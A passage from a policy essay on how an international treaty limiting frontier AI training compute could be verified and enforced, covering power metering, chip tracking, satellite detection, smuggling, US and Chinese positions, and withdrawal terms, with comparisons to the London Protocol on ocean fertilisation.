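Power meters could help enforce the rule, but they could not prove compliance. Suppose the alignment study had permission only for its first stage of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its 50,000 chips would finish in about 17 days and, at roughly 1 kilowatt each, use 21 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the meter showed 35 gigawatt-hours, the laboratory would have to explain the excess. But a reading of 21 would not show that the chips had run the approved experiment. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published figures for how often power monitoring mistakes other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

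Ansari rated 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use, and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are available today, but they are little use against a government that has its own computers. A tamper-resistant counter inside each chip would be far better. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features and another four years to get them into enough chips. If work began now, inspectors could rely on the features between 2032 and 2034.

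Ansari argues that the counters need only meet the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering may be possible but must leave evidence that someone can find later.

None of these devices can show whether a run is legitimate research. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that an ideal agreement might have inspectors check that a developer was following an approved safety case. They use limits on training compute as a stand-in because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for such checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that passes between a group of computers and the outside world. This record could help show whether a research model's output had left those computers, but not its intended use.

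### Finding what nobody has declared

New chips are easier to find than existing ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, or stop production if that failed.

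Chips already in use are harder to find. Researchers have traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run chips with the combined performance of 10,000 Nvidia H100s. Smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out that a government trying hard could conceal much larger ones.

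How much this matters depends on the treaty's compute limit. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in two of the eight proposals, but only a month to reach 10²⁵ and three days to reach 10²⁴, the limit in MIRI's draft. Satellites would therefore be a good check on a high limit but a poor one on a low limit. MIRI's draft compensates by requiring monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, so governments would have to find and register a great many small clusters.

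Each time the parties lowered the limit to keep up with more efficient training, violations would become easier to hide.

Enforcing the rule also means acting on violations once they are found. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss detection but not what should happen next. Canada knew who was behind the Haida Gwaii release, yet nobody seems to have been convicted.

### Who would have to join

The United States belongs to the London Convention but not the Protocol. It signed the Protocol in 1998, and President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate in 2007, but the Senate has not approved it. China has belonged to both treaties since 2006. Neither country has accepted the 2013 amendment, which in late 2025 still needed 28 more acceptances to enter into force.

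America's absence from the Protocol matters less than it might seem, because US dumping law already requires a permit for work like the ExOIS trials. Hardly anyone is trying to fertilise the ocean on a large scale anyway. The main worry at sea is that a company could register its ship in one of the dozens of countries outside both treaties.

Frontier AI depends on far fewer countries. Of the AI compute installed since 2022, 72 per cent is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Five American companies owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. China's ownership figure is lower partly because it leaves out smuggled chips.

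A treaty with only those two members would cover about four-fifths of the world's AI compute, but a treaty without the United States would miss most of it.

China's share of AI computing power can do enough to matter, even though it looks small. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted the cooling units on four buildings in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

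If all those chips were used to train one model, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days. China therefore has far less compute than the United States but easily enough to break a treaty on its own. The estimate also demonstrates remote verification. Two researchers used commercial images to find the site and estimate roughly what was in it, but their 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents is too wide to enforce a precise limit.

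### What the smuggling shows

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a test of enforcement through hardware. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

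Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, was also worried about intermediaries in other countries and about remote access. He cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand without moving the chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A treaty that tracked only where chips were would not detect this use, so cloud providers would have to know their customers.

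Huang gave no figure, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about eight times the capacity of the Inner Mongolian site and roughly a third of all China's AI compute. Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap of that size is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons.

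The United States wants its chip export controls to keep China behind in AI, and they can do that even if some chips get through, because China still has much less compute. A ban on training would need tighter controls, because anyone who obtained enough chips for one large run could train the model that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

But the smuggling happened under rules that China opposes, so its officials had little reason to stop it. If China joined a treaty, its own customs officers and police would be responsible for finding illegal chips. The smuggling record is therefore better evidence of what would happen if China stayed out than if it joined.

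### What a state would give up

Ocean fertilisation was easy to restrict because few governments wanted it. Scientists disagree about whether it works. If it does, every country benefits from the carbon dioxide removed, whoever pays for the ships, so a government that stays out loses almost nothing to a rival that goes ahead.

Frontier AI differs from ocean fertilisation in how much is spent on it and who benefits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of the Inner Mongolian site at $6.4 billion, forty times what ExOIS sought for its whole research programme, and that is only one site, in a country that is behind in AI. Most of the benefit goes to the developer and its government, which may use the model for intelligence work, cyberattacks or weapons. At the December hearing, Scott called AI a global race, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, warned about the Chinese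 military using American AI. Both senators oppose China having the chips, though they disagree about a great deal else.

Each government would therefore like the other to stop more than it would like to stop itself. Baker and colleagues argue that verification matters for this reason, since a state might accept limits if it were confident that its rival was also keeping to them. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated after the Cuban missile crisis.

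I suspect verification is a smaller obstacle than persuading the leading states to join. If their leaders think the main danger is a rival having the better model, at least the state that is ahead will see even a perfectly verified treaty as giving up its lead. Stopping makes sense for both sides if they are more worried about losing control of the models themselves.

 

### American approval without published rules

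The United States already holds back some frontier models, though it has no public rule for doing so. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. An article on the legal site Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have required licences without authority from Congress.

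The administration found such authority in the export laws. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. PYMNTS reported that the administration then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. It quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, who described the result as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

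Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats this as licensing in practice. Think tanks with quite different politics agree. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, describes the framework as voluntary in name only, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it involuntary preapproval.

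The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The campaign group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release any information.

These events show that Washington can take a model off the market within days. They are less useful as a precedent for a treaty on training, because both companies had already trained their models. Other governments also couldn't check a decision made under secret criteria, whereas under the London framework a government should publish its assessment. Conner asks whether the US framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the United States would have to change that framework before admitting international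 inspectors.

President Trump's statements on AI regulation are mixed. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A treaty that bound China equally might meet the condition in his first statement, but it would be hard to reconcile with the second. A formal treaty would also need approval by two-thirds of the Senate, which has not approved the London Protocol since receiving it in 2007.

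### China's position

China is more willing than the United States to talk about international rules for AI, but the rules it has proposed would not stop anyone from training a model. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 supports a central role for the United Nations, common safety standards and help for poorer countries, but sets no limit on training compute. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the same time.

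At home, China regulates AI services more openly than the United States does. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. The rules exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. So in both countries the state's main checks come at release, after a developer has trained its frontier model.

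Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that the Chinese government appeared to be retreating from stricter safety proposals for fear of falling behind. China would also have its own reason to object to a treaty that froze development now, because the United States has about seven times as much compute. It might ask for more chips in return for joining, which is nearly the opposite of what the senators want.

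### Trade measures against non-members

Several treaties put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, may not trade in those chemicals with non-members. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may send nerve agents and other Schedule 1 chemicals only to one another. The London Protocol has a small measure of this kind, a ban on exporting waste to other countries for dumping at sea.

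For AI, the obvious measure is to withhold chips, the machines that make them, and cloud computing from non-members. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only MIRI's draft would restrict non-members' access to the cloud, which is surprising because many developers rent their computers.

This could work well against a country that imports its chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study which found that very strict export controls can backfire by pushing a rival to develop its own industry faster. That is a real risk over a decade or more, but China's chip industry has not yet closed the gap. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026. Losing foreign chips would therefore hurt China, although smuggling would reduce the effect.

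Trade measures would do little to persuade the United States to join, because its companies design most AI chips and own most AI data centres. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could refuse to supply those companies, but they seem very unlikely to, because they depend on the United States for their defence or much of their trade.

A trade ban also can't keep out a model that a non-member has published. Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so people in member countries could download a model that their own companies were forbidden to train.

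### Making it costly to leave

A party can leave the London Protocol with a year's notice once it has been a member for two years. That is harmless for a treaty on dumping, because a state that leaves to fertilise the sea gains very little from being first. Under a similar AI treaty, a government could use the year to plan a large training run and begin it on the day its membership ended. Japan's departure from the whaling convention shows that a state may leave a treaty that restricts an industry it wants to keep.

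The parties could require longer notice of withdrawal and agree in advance to cut off chip supplies to any state that left. The cutoff would be a weaker penalty than it seems, because the state would keep the chips it already had. Those chips last for years, and a single frontier training run takes months.

A stronger version would put the chips under joint control, so that large training runs needed approval from several governments. Ansari describes such a proposal but not a detailed design. The hardware is years away, and a government that left the treaty could try to remove the controls, though doing so would probably take time and leave evidence. Many states would also see foreign control of their computers as violating their sovereignty. Governments will be more reluctant to join a treaty that is harder to leave, and the two whose membership matters most are the best able to refuse.

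### Starting with a few

The 2013 amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the Protocol's parties accept it, and most of them have no plans to fertilise the ocean. An AI treaty could instead take effect once the United States and China had both accepted it, with the countries that supply chips and chip-making machines joining at the start or soon afterwards. This would avoid waiting decades for governments that have no frontier developers. Those governments would reasonably object to being left out of decisions about a danger they share.

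Before agreeing to a prohibition, the two governments could tell each other about every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and let inspectors test their meters at one data centre in each country. Neither would have to give up a model, and both would find out whether the equipment worked before they had to rely on it. But each would reveal something about its computers to its main rival, and may refuse for that reason alone.

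Companies could start sooner. OpenAI has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, and Anthropic has offered to work on better measures. Since five companies own most of the world's AI compute, a few contracts could cover much of that compute. For example, cloud providers could refuse to host a training run above an agreed size unless an outside reviewer had approved it.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have a conflict of interest as enforcers, because they build models or have invested in companies that do. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree. A company could leave a voluntary agreement whenever a competitor pulled ahead, which is when the agreement would be most needed. Governments could reduce that risk by making the agreed terms licence conditions, and the American government has already shown that it can impose conditions on a release without a treaty.
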